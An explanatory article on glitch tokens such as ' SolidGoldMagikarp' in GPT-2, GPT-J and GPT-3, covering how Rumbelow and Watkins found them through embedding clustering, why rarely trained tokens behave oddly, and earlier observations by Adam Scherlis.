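# Glitch tokens in GPT models and how quickly they were read as a safety problem

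## What are glitch tokens, and how were they found?

A glitch token is a short piece of text that causes abnormal behaviour in a language model, a program that continues or answers text by predicting what comes next. The most common symptom is that the model fails to repeat the token when asked. In early 2023, when users asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". An older OpenAI model, a version of GPT-3 named davinci-instruct-beta, returned "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot". Both systems repeated ordinary words correctly.

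On 5 February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described the effect in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The next day they added measurements and further experiments in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. Both were working in SERI MATS (now MATS), a training programme for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Others had already come across some of the strings. Rumbelow and Watkins called the tokens "anomalous", "weird" or "forbidden", and the name "glitch token" was in use by the middle of the month. The main cause is that these strings are in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in their training text.

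### Tokens and embeddings

Before a GPT model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary for GPT-2 and GPT-3 has 50,257 entries. In *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, Willison (2023) ran "The dog eats the apples" through the GPT-2 tokenizer and got five tokens: "The" (464), " dog" (3290), " eats" (25365), " the" (262) and " apples" (22514). The space before a word is part of the token, and capitalization matters, so "The" and " the" are unrelated entries. The same sentence in Spanish took eight tokens because the vocabulary has no single entry for "perro" or "manzanas", so the tokenizer built them from fragments.

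The vocabulary is built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The procedure doesn't check whether a unit is a word, so any string that occurs often enough gets an entry. One example is " davidjl" (entry 23282), which Willison traced to the name of a Reddit user with more than 163,000 posts in a forum devoted to counting upwards. Some entries also show successive merges. Entries 30897, 30898 and 30899 are "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint", and each of the last two adds a piece to the front of the string before it. Entry 30905 is "rawdownload", and entry 30906 joins it to "cloneembedreportprint" to make "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint".

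The model receives only the token's number. The number 43453 doesn't indicate that the token's text begins with S or refers to gold and a carp-like Pokémon. A model can learn to use a token, or even to spell it, only from the places where that token occurred in training.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 a new vocabulary, although Rumbelow and Watkins had expected it to keep that of its predecessors. In 2026 Willison treated GPT-5 and GPT-6 as using yet another vocabulary, though OpenAI had not confirmed this for GPT-6. A list of glitch tokens therefore applies to a particular vocabulary and the models trained with it.

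Inside the model each token number points to an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that shares GPT-2's tokens. One can treat such a list as a set of coordinates, which makes every token a point in a space of 768 or 4,096 dimensions. The distance between two tokens a and b is then the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one, with more terms than in school geometry:

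d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. Two other terms matter for the discovery. The norm of a token is its distance from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. The centroid is the average of all 50,257 embeddings, the centre of the cloud they form. A small norm is easy to confuse with closeness to the centroid, but if the cloud sits off to one side of the origin, the token with the smallest norm lies on the edge facing the origin, while the token nearest the centroid lies in the middle.

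### A side effect of a search for prompts

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident while trying to find the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen output. They took the idea from feature visualisation, a technique for image classifiers. A researcher starts with random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish", adjusts every pixel slightly to raise that score, and repeats. This process is called gradient descent. The resulting picture is crowded with scales and fins and does not look like a photograph, but it helps show what the network has learned. If the "goldfish" picture showed only water, it would reveal that the classifier had learned to detect ponds.

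This method is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly redder. The two researchers instead adjusted embeddings, which are lists of numbers and can be changed by small amounts. But nearly all of the space between tokens is empty, and a solution there doesn't correspond to anything a person could type.

Rumbelow outlined the remedy in a comment on the forum. The search starts from sensible places, either the centres of clusters of tokens or points near the target output. It holds every embedding at length 1, and it adds a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest real token. Written out, the quantity to minimise has roughly this form, where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the prompt and λ sets the weight of the penalty:

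−log p(target | e₁, …, eₙ) + λ · Σ (distance from eᵢ to the nearest token)

The first term falls as the target output becomes more probable, and the second falls as the prompt approaches legal text. For outputs longer than one token, the code optimised the average probability of the target tokens across their positions, which took much longer. The authors proposed using the method to draw out what a model knows, automate the search for good prompts and generate adversarial inputs, which are built to make a model go wrong. *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026) still describes the underlying problem as open, and also attacks it with gradient descent, on prompts in which each position holds a probability distribution over tokens.

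Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd strings while grouping the token embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It picks k starting centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Many of the groups made sense, and they stayed largely the same across different random starts. To learn what each group was about, the researchers looked up the token nearest its centre, which should have been a typical member.

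Across repeated runs, the same few strings kept appearing as the nearest token to the centres of quite different groups. They included control characters, " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the groups whose centres they were nearest to, and tended to collect in a few groups of their own.

Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively attributed this apparent contradiction to the nature of 768-dimensional space. In many dimensions, the members of a group can all lie some distance from their common centre, each in a different direction, leaving the middle empty. A token that is moderately close to everything can then be nearer to that centre than any member is, while being even nearer to the centre of another group. A reader with the username justin_dan later told Rumbelow and Watkins that mathematicians call this hubness, where a few points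 become near neighbours of a disproportionate number of others as the number of dimensions increases.

They first guessed that the strings had the smallest norms in the vocabulary, but when they checked, this was wrong. They then guessed that many of the strings lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, and the published figures for GPT-J support this. The average token is 1.003 from the centroid, and ordinary tokens such as " Paul" and " Russian" are at almost exactly that distance. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth-nearest token at 0.063, about sixteen times closer than average. The nearest, " attRot", is at 0.062, and " davidjl" is at 0.068.

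The pattern is weaker in the smallest GPT-2 model. The token nearest the centroid is " externalToEVA", at a distance of 1.53 against an average of 3.39, and most of the other nearby tokens are control characters or fragments of bytes. But the tokens farthest from the centroid include "soDeliveryDate" (5.41) and "inventoryQuantity" (5.23), both of which are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the pattern reverses. The nearest tokens are common ones such as " It" and " That", while "rawdownload", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome" are among the farthest, at about 3.3 against an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, but did not test, that the models' embeddings might have had different starting values before training. So although nearness to the centroid led them to glitch tokens, it can't be used to define them.

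### Asking the models to repeat the strings

The two researchers found nothing substantial about the strings on Google, so they tried ChatGPT, which returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". They then wrote twelve polite requests to repeat a given string, with only small differences in wording and punctuation. ChatGPT was poorly suited to these tests because it offered no settings and OpenAI kept changing it. They moved to davinci-instruct-beta, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and which they could run at temperature 0.

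Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's output. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high T spreads the probability over many tokens. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, so at temperature 0 the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

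Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They compared the answers with the originals by pattern matching that ignored capitalization and quotation marks. The model repeated the great majority, sometimes with hyphens between the letters. They sorted the few thousand tokens that were still suspect into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This second filter left 374 tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the vocabulary.

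They judged about 133 of the 374 to be "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly the ends of familiar words, which seldom stand alone in text. ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website" and "ignty" to "sovereignty". Both ChatGPT and davinci-instruct-beta could produce these fragments in some context, and failed only when the fragment had to stand alone. When given the weird ones, ChatGPT stalled or substituted something unrelated, or davinci-instruct-beta produced bizarre or hostile text.

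The authors called their search "somewhat ad hoc" and their working definition fuzzy, so the numbers should be treated as approximate. A token was removed from the list if either model copied it successfully even once. The test also looked only for failures to copy, so a token that a model could repeat but that disrupted its output in some other way would have passed. The boundary between the two classes also shifted. The authors soon extended the weird list to 141 tokens, and at least two strings, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear on both published lists.

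When asked for one of the weird tokens, ChatGPT typically printed an opening quotation mark and stopped. It replaced a few tokens with a fixed substitute, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan". With the long nested strings, it sometimes got as far as the first weird token inside the larger one before stopping.

The output of davinci-instruct-beta was much more varied, and Rumbelow and Watkins sorted it into ten categories. Some responses were evasive, such as claiming not to have heard. Others gave a different word with similar opening letters or a related theme, or another glitch token, sometimes even one that the model failed to produce when asked for it directly. Some spelled out a word that nobody had mentioned, or explained how to pronounce one. Others contained insults, statements that the user lacked authorisation, or references to deities. For " guiActiveUn" the model produced "You are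 not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

That last pair came from a single prompt at temperature 0, which should always give the same answer. Many of the tokens made the output vary in this way. The authors guessed that the leading candidates for the next token had almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors decided between them. People with inside knowledge of GPT told them that such errors were real but rare.

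The authors picked the catalogue's striking cases from many thousands of completions, produced with twelve prompt wordings and repeated runs. They did not report how often the insults occurred, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they were. The only overall share they estimated was for " newcom", an ordinary fragment of "newcomer" that all the models could repeat, which appeared in around 15 per cent of the completions. They could not explain why without GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI had not released.

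Tests with slightly altered spellings are fairly strong evidence that the token itself, rather than the strangeness of the spelling, was the trigger. VICE's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, a press account with interviews of both authors, describes the reporters' own test, in which ChatGPT answered "182" to "TheNitromeFan" but repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly. Watkins told them that GPT-3 had also handled strings similar to "StreamerBot" without difficulty. Changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the string into different pieces, most of them common, and the problem disappears.

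Rumbelow and Watkins ran a more controlled comparison in the second post. GPT-2 and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions, so failing to repeat a string on request would prove little. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt had three lines, each with one string repeated on both sides of an arrow ("Turntable", " expectation", "215"), then a fourth line with the test string on the left and a blank on the right. They tested 85 glitch tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

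| Model | Where most glitch tokens lie | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | near the centroid | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | far from the centroid | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | near the centroid | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string but failed to copy four in five of the glitch tokens. Unfamiliar spelling therefore cannot be the cause, and neither can instruction training, which none of the three models had. GPT2-xl scored better and is also the model whose glitch tokens lie far from the centroid, so the authors suggested that closeness to the centroid might itself hinder copying. They offered this only as a hypothesis to explore, and three models that differ in size and training are weak evidence for it. They also raised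 the possibility that training rarely or never involved the glitch tokens, in which case their embeddings may have stayed close to their starting values.

The strings turned up during a check on whether some clusters made sense, and each later step followed from curiosity about the previous result. No threat model, meaning an account of who or what might do harm and how, guided the work. Adversarial inputs were among the proposed uses of the prompt generation method, but that method did not produce the strings. In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins explained prompt generation before the tokens and gave the two equal prominence.

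They were less exact about the timing. In the first post they dated the work to "the past two months", which reaches back to early December 2022, and in the second to January 2023. The two dates could both be right if they spent the earlier weeks on the prompt method and found the tokens later, but they did not say so or give a date for the first sighting. When they first tried " Smartstocks", ChatGPT returned "Followers"; "a couple of weeks later" it returned "406"; by the time they wrote the post it stalled. They must therefore have been testing the tokens on ChatGPT by about 22 January, at least two weeks before they told anyone on the forum.

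## Why do models fail on these tokens?

The accepted explanation is that models rarely see these tokens in training. Developers choose a tokenizer's entries by counting strings in one collection of text and then train the model on another, so a string can be common enough in the first to get an entry but hardly ever occur in the second. Land and Bartolo (2024) give this as the cause in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a peer-reviewed paper on finding such tokens automatically. Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested it in February 2023, and Adam Scherlis had made much the same guess before them.

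The mismatch explains why a model has had no training on a token, but not why the token has an odd position among the embeddings or why ChatGPT answered "distribute" rather than some other word. Forum members proposed several explanations in February 2023, but most of them hold for only some models.

### How a username earns a token

Suppose the text used to build a vocabulary contains only four words. "xom", the username of someone who posts constantly, occurs 10 times, "cat" 6 times, "car" 5 times and "tom" twice. Starting from single letters, byte-pair encoding makes these merges:

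| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + m | 12 | om |
| 2 | c + a | 11 | ca |
| 3 | x + om | 10 | xom |
| 4 | ca + t | 6 | cat |

If the vocabulary is full after four merges, the username has its own entry and the ordinary word "car" doesn't, so the tokenizer splits "car" into "ca" and "r".

The developers then leave the forum where this user posts out of the training text, because its pages contain little worth learning. "cat", "car" and "tom" still appear in the remaining text. The vocabulary is already fixed, so "xom" keeps its entry, but it never appears in training. The Reddit counting forum behind " davidjl" is a plausible real example of a forum left out this way.

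A token can also go without training when nobody has removed any text. Byte-pair encoding keeps its intermediate merges, but the tokenizer uses longer entries wherever it can. " TheNitrome" is entry 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42090, which suggests that the shorter string rarely occurred outside the longer one. Wherever the full username appears, the tokenizer picks the longer token, so the model gets no training on " TheNitrome".

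The fragment " practition" also seldom appears on its own, because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own vocabulary entries. One search of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, found only 13 uses, mostly misspellings and words broken across lines. Many other glitch tokens may also be rare rather than absent, but nobody outside OpenAI can count them in GPT-3's training text.

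### What training does to an absent token

A GPT model uses a token's numbers in two places. When the token is part of the input, the model looks up its embedding. When the model predicts the next token, it has already turned the preceding text into a hidden state h, a list of numbers, and it scores every token i in the vocabulary by comparing h with that token's unembedding uᵢ:

zᵢ = uᵢ · h

The dot means: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results. (Some analyses also add a fixed bias for each token.) The softmax formula given earlier, with T = 1, turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Training then looks at the token that really came next, call it y, and tries to reduce the loss:

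L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one score gives pᵢ − 1 for the token that came next and pᵢ for every other token. Since zᵢ changes with uᵢ at the rate h, the gradient for the unembedding is that number times h. Gradient descent with step size η therefore makes these changes:

- for the token that came next: uᵢ ← uᵢ + η(1 − pᵢ)h
- for every other token: uᵢ ← uᵢ − ηpᵢh

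A token absent from the training text is never the next token, so only the second line applies to it. At every position, training moves the token's unembedding away from the current hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the token.

Here is one training step with a vocabulary of three tokens, " cat", " sat" and " xom", where " xom" is absent from the training text. The hidden state is (2, 1), the step size is 0.5, and the next token is " cat".

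| Token | Unembedding before | Score | Probability | Change | Unembedding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.506 | (+0.494, +0.247) | (1.494, 0.247) |
| " sat" | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.186 | (−0.186, −0.093) | (−0.186, 0.907) |
| " xom" | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.307 | (−0.307, −0.154) | (0.193, 0.346) |

With the same hidden state, " xom" would now get a probability of 0.071. Next, suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and the next token is " sat". The model gives " xom" a probability of 0.164, so its unembedding moves by (−0.082, −0.164) to (0.111, 0.183). After two steps, the unembeddings of " cat" and " sat" have each moved once towards a hidden state and once away from one, while that of " xom" has moved away both times.

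Over a whole training run, these pushes add up to −η Σ pₐh, where pₐ is the absent token's probability at each position. To the extent that hidden states share a direction, all absent tokens drift the opposite way. If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel. The absent tokens also become more alike, because tokens with higher scores get larger pushes.

If a token never appears in the training input, changing its embedding can't change the loss, so the gradient for that embedding is zero. The embedding keeps its random starting values unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step.

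No training example has therefore shaped an absent token's input list, while training has repeatedly adjusted its output list to keep the token from being chosen. A model needs both lists to repeat a string. GPT-J could copy all 100 nonsense strings because the tokenizer breaks them into common pieces, which the model had often copied during training.

### Tied and untied embeddings

GPT-2 uses one list for both the embedding and the unembedding, a design called weight tying. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*, Thomas (2026) tried weight tying in his own small model because the original GPT-2 weights use it. In the smallest GPT-2 model, tying removes the need for a second list of 50,257 × 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million.

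Neel Nanda, who wrote a software library for examining the insides of language models, pointed out in a comment under the first post that training a tied model still changes the embedding of an absent token. The output side adjusts the shared numbers at every step to give the token a low score, while the input side never adjusts them because the token never appears in the training text. When a user types the token, the model has to read those same numbers as input.

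Nanda believed that GPT-3 was untied because someone who had worked on it had told him so. He expected it to have the two separate faults described above, and he thought the clusters in GPT-2 were an artefact of tying and would not appear in GPT-3. He added that even in GPT-2 the effective unembedding is not an exact copy of the embedding, because the model rescales each coordinate of the hidden state just before the output, and that the two differ most for the rarest tokens.

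Another reader pointed to GPT-J, an untied model with GPT-2's vocabulary, as a way to test whether tying causes the crowding. GPT-J's glitch tokens crowd around the centroid far more tightly than those of either GPT-2 model that Rumbelow and Watkins measured, so tying can't be the general cause. Tying also doesn't determine where the tokens end up, since GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are both tied and their glitch tokens lie at opposite extremes of distance from the centroid.

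The derivation may explain part of the puzzle about the two GPT-2 models. In GPT2-small, the 21 tokens nearest the centroid all lie between 1.530 and 1.537 from it. In GPT2-xl, the 20 farthest lie between 3.321 and 3.340. Such uniform distances would be expected if the absent tokens had drifted together to a single place away from the centroid. That place would then be relatively near or far depending on how widely the ordinary tokens are spread, and the average distance from the centroid is 3.39 in the small model and 1.84 in the large one. However, equal distances don't prove a shared location, and this reasoning doesn't explain why the tokens would have drifted farther in the large model.

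GPT-J needs a separate explanation because its glitch tokens lie so close together, which is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the common view that glitch tokens hardly moved from their random starting values. *Mapping the semantic void*, a later LessWrong post on the geometry of these embeddings, reports this view and gives the relevant measurements. GPT-J's centroid lies 1.718 from the origin. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, so it must lie between about 1.66 and 1.78 from the origin. If the starting values were scattered independently around zero, untrained tokens of that length would point in unrelated directions and lie about 2.4 apart. But any two of the 19 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins list as nearest the centroid are at most 0.13 apart.

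So either these tokens all started from almost the same point, or something moved them there together. This could happen if the model adds a single learned offset to every embedding, and each token's own contribution starts small and stays small when no text trains it. A forum reader found a large constant offset of this kind in GPT-Neo, another EleutherAI model. This explanation is a conjecture for GPT-J, but the general claim that the tokens received little training doesn't depend on it.

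### Hubness and anisotropy

Several readers thought that known properties of high-dimensional data could explain the finding. One, who did not understand the fuss, attributed it to hubness and cited music retrieval researchers who had struggled to explain why their system kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song.

The geometry is short. Let two tokens lie at distances r and s from the centroid, with an angle θ between their directions as seen from there. The distance d between them follows from the law of cosines:

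d² = r² + s² − 2rs cos θ

With thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to 0. In GPT-J, an ordinary token's distance from the centre is s ≈ 1.003. Two ordinary tokens are about √(1.003² + 1.003²) ≈ 1.42 apart, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only √(0.063² + 1.003²) ≈ 1.00 from either of them. For almost any token, a token near the centre is therefore closer than almost all others. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed this when they listed the tokens nearest to " newcom" and found similar lists for nearly every token they tried.

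Hubness is a good explanation of how the strings were found, but it doesn't explain why these particular tokens are in the middle or why models fail on them. In GPT2-xl, the glitch tokens lie at the edge, where a hub is least likely, and the model still failed to copy about half of them.

Anisotropy comes closer to explaining the failures. A set of embeddings is anisotropic if they point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone, so that the angles between them carry less information. The usual measure is the average cosine of the angle between two token embeddings as seen from the origin, which is about 0 for embeddings with no preferred direction. *Mapping the semantic void* reports GPT-J token norms of about 2 and a centroid 1.718 from the origin. The average cosine is roughly 1.718² / 2² ≈ 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees, so GPT-J's embeddings are strongly anisotropic.

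A commenter under the first post quoted research that traces the cone to a specific part of the gradient on rare tokens. This fits the derivation above, in which nearly every step pushes rare tokens away from the hidden state. Chen (2024) also found that GPT-2 models represent extremely infrequent tokens differently in their embedding matrices. In a tied model, the push also changes the input embeddings, so it can explain both the cone and the peculiar inputs. GPT-J's input embeddings also form a cone, but the output gradient never reaches them, so something else must have produced it, perhaps the same shared offset.

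### Tokens that can never come out on top

Two forum posts later in February 2023 examined whether some tokens are impossible for a model to output at temperature 0, when the software always picks the token with the highest score.

The post of 14 February conjectured that glitch tokens are interior points: that they lie inside the shape formed by stretching a skin around all the other tokens (the convex hull). An interior token's unembedding is a weighted average of others, uₜ = Σ wₛuₛ, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For any hidden state h its score is then

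uₜ · h = Σ wₛ(uₛ · h) ≤ the highest uₛ · h

The interior token's score is an average of other tokens' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So whatever the preceding text, some other token scores at least as high.

To test this, the author tried random directions and recorded which token ranked first in each. About 1 per cent of the vocabulary, 510 tokens, never ranked first. These included 85 of the 133 weird tokens (64 per cent), among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", where one would expect one or two weird tokens by chance. As a control, the author repeated the test with 50,257 random embeddings, and each ranked first at least 16 times.

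The association is strong, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. Of the weird tokens, 48 did score highest in at least one sampled direction, and 425 of the tokens that never did are not on the weird list. Random sampling can also miss a token that scores highest only in a narrow range of directions, so it can't establish that a token is inside the hull. Being inside the hull also can't explain every glitch token in GPT2-xl, because the token farthest from the centroid is always at a corner of the hull, and in that model it is the glitch token "rawdownload".

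The post of 26 February used exact methods on the GPT-2 models to distinguish tokens that are hard to produce from tokens that are impossible to produce. A token t is hard to produce if a hidden state pointing along its unembedding uₜ gives some other token s a higher score, which happens when uₜ · uₛ > uₜ · uₜ. It is impossible to produce if no hidden state gives it the highest score. The author used linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to search for a state that does.

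In GPT2-small, 14 printable tokens were hard to produce, and the search found no working direction for 11 of them. In GPT2-xl, 33 were hard to produce and only 4 were impossible, which suggested that most glitch tokens in large models would be difficult but possible to output. The author then noticed that the calculation had left out the bias term, reran it, and found all 33 impossible. According to a later notice at the top of the post, there is another bug, and the number of impossible tokens is expected to be lower than the text reports, so the counts are not reliable enough to support conclusions.

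The token that ranked above the hard ones was almost always the fragment " pione" in GPT2-small and "rawdownload" in GPT2-xl. This is relevant to the drift described earlier, and it would follow if the hard tokens all pointed in much the same direction.

The author had also predicted, in an earlier comment, that GPT2-small would produce " pione" or a word such as "pioneer" when asked for one of these tokens, and suspected that a similar substitution explained "distribute". When tested, GPT2-small failed to output the tokens, but it didn't produce " pione". A real hidden state evidently doesn't point straight along the unembedding of the requested token.

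More generally, a blocked output can't fully explain the failure, because a model doesn't need the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" to print the word SolidGoldMagikarp. It could write the word with smaller tokens, or letter by letter, as davinci-instruct-beta sometimes did with ordinary words. But it would need to have learned which letters the input token stands for, and it can't learn that if the token had no training. The fault on the input side must therefore contribute to the failure.

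Rumbelow and Watkins saw GPT-3 print " Dragonbound" when they asked for a different glitch token, although a direct request for " Dragonbound" always returned "Deity". This is weaker evidence against blocked outputs than it seems, because here too the text alone doesn't show whether the model used the single token or assembled the word from "Dragon" and "bound".

### Varying answers at temperature 0

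The likely cause of these variations is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. If the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order on different calls, the scores will differ slightly.

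One reader reported that natural prompts also gave varying results on OpenAI's systems, where the probability of a likely token could change by about 1 per cent from call to call. A 1 per cent change in a probability corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in a score. This alters the output only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, but once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, as in "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", which first differ at the third word.

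Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that glitch tokens leave a model maximally uncertain, which would make near-ties between possible next tokens common. Another forum member's measurements of next-token probabilities support this for only some models. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", davinci-instruct-beta, the model whose answers kept changing, gave its most likely first token a probability of only 23 per cent, so other tokens could have been close behind. But an untrained token can evidently also make a model almost certain of a wrong answer. The later OpenAI model text-davinci-002 gave the fragment "dis" a probability of 99.99 per cent after the words "The word is".

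### What remains unexplained

The same measurements narrow down where "distribute" came from. After that opening, code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI developed text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, split most of its probability between "dis" (32.0 per cent) and "dist" (32.7 per cent). The older base models gave each fragment far less than 1 per cent. Code-davinci-002 produced both "disperse" and "distribute". Of its descendants, text-davinci-002 produced "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT produced "distribute".

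So the association arose before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions, and that training only affected which of two variants the model produced. The association is also specific to one family of models, rather than a property of the string or the vocabulary. The token's nearly untrained embedding may have happened to lie near those of words about spreading things out, but checking this guess would require the embeddings of code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has not released.

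Models produced "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "406" for " Smartstocks". Both are usernames from the counting forum, where a name usually sits next to a number, and a reader suggested that the models had picked up this association. If so, the tokens must have appeared in training. A few occurrences might teach a model that a token goes with numbers without teaching it the spelling. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

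Distance from the centroid doesn't predict how odd the answers are. " petertodd", which produced some of the strangest text in the collection, is the 74th-nearest token to the centroid in GPT-J but lies at an average distance in the two GPT-2 models. " gmaxwell", another username, caused much milder problems in GPT-3 and lies close to the median distance in GPT2-small. Watkins conceded that positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J can't show why a token disrupts GPT-3, whose embeddings might be arranged quite differently.

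*Mapping the semantic void* offers indirect evidence about that arrangement. It inserted invented embeddings, which belong to no token, into GPT-J and prompted the model to define them. For the embedding at the centroid, GPT-J returned "a person who is not a member of a group". GPT-3 returned nearly the same phrase when asked to define " guiActiveUn", and defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture". The resemblance suggests that GPT-3 handles glitch tokens much as GPT-J handles points with no learned meaning. It is little evidence of where the tokens lie, because random points at an ordinary distance from GPT-J's centroid also produced definitions about members of groups, and rewording the prompt changed the answers near the centroid.

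The recurring fragments and the hostility remain to be explained. Besides " newcom", davinci-instruct-beta kept returning "slaught", "senal" and "volunte", which are pieces of "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer", in reply to unrelated glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether these fragments occupy special positions in GPT-3's embedding space, and found no sign of the recurring " newcom" replies in GPT-2 or GPT-J. Grandiose and menacing text did occur in another model. GPT2-xl, which had no instruction training, occasionally answered a request to repeat a glitch token by declaring itself the most powerful entity in the universe. A model has to produce some text even when its input has no learned meaning, and its training text contains plenty of insults and scripture. None of the February accounts explains why it produced those rather than something dull.

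## Who had noticed the tokens before February 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-2's vocabulary in 2019, so for more than three years anyone could open the list and find " SolidGoldMagikarp" at entry 43453. But the list doesn't show how a model handles a string. Before the first post appeared on 5 February 2023, Adam Scherlis had found that many of the odd tokens cluster among GPT-2's embeddings, and several people had later seen OpenAI's models fail to repeat one of them. These were separate observations, and Scherlis seems to have been the first to connect them in writing.

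### A "wastebasket" in GPT-2's embeddings

Scherlis found the crowded region in December 2021 while working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wanted to see how much he could learn about the smallest GPT-2 model from its embeddings and a few scaling parameters, without examining the layers that do the processing. In 2022 he published his working document, mostly unedited, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research.

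He noticed the tokens during an experiment that he tried just to see what would happen. He removed all of the model's processing layers, so that the embedding of the input token went straight to the output. Because GPT-2 uses the same numbers to read and to write a token, the stripped model scores each candidate v for an input token u by

u · v = |u| |v| cos θ

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two embeddings and θ is the angle between them. The score of u against itself is |u|². The model therefore returns the token it was given unless some other token satisfies |v| cos θ > |u|, which requires an embedding that points in nearly the same direction and is longer. If |u| is 3, |v| is 4 and the angle is 30 degrees, u scores 9 and v scores about 10.4, so the model returns v. This is the same condition that defines a hard-to-produce token.

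Almost all tokens returned themselves. Scherlis could explain one group of exceptions, in which a word with a space in front returned the same word without the space. The two versions have similar embeddings, and the embedding of the version with the space tends to be shorter. He found the other exceptions more confusing. They included unprintable bytes and strings that looked like web page code, and they often returned "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which has one of the 20 longest embeddings in the vocabulary.

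Scherlis then plotted each token's embedding length against coordinate 138, which tends to be higher for common tokens. Many of the tokens that had failed to return themselves formed a tight clump. Their embeddings were short and almost identical in length, but they were not the shortest in the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins later guessed that the strings they had found had the shortest embeddings, but had to discard the idea. Scherlis's plot was already evidence against it, at least for this model.

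His best guess was that the clump was "a sort of wastebasket" for tokens that occur in machine-readable files and were useless to the model. He suggested that these strings might have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in WebText, the text used to train GPT-2. Several of them seemed to come from the websites of the bridal retailer David's Bridal, the Nature Conservancy, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. He thought the tokenizer's text might have contained too many pages from such sites.

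This is essentially the explanation researchers accept today, and he wrote it down fourteen months before the first post. The word "wastebasket" is a little misleading because it suggests that the model puts the tokens there for a reason. The gradient calculation shows that they can also end up together as a by-product of training.

Scherlis also came close to finding the glitches. He gave two of the strings to the original GPT-3 model, davinci, to continue. It continued "natureconservancy" with a working address for an image on the Nature Conservancy's website. It continued "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" with product codes and colour options from David's Bridal pages, tending towards one dress in teal blue. Both strings are on the later list of weird tokens.

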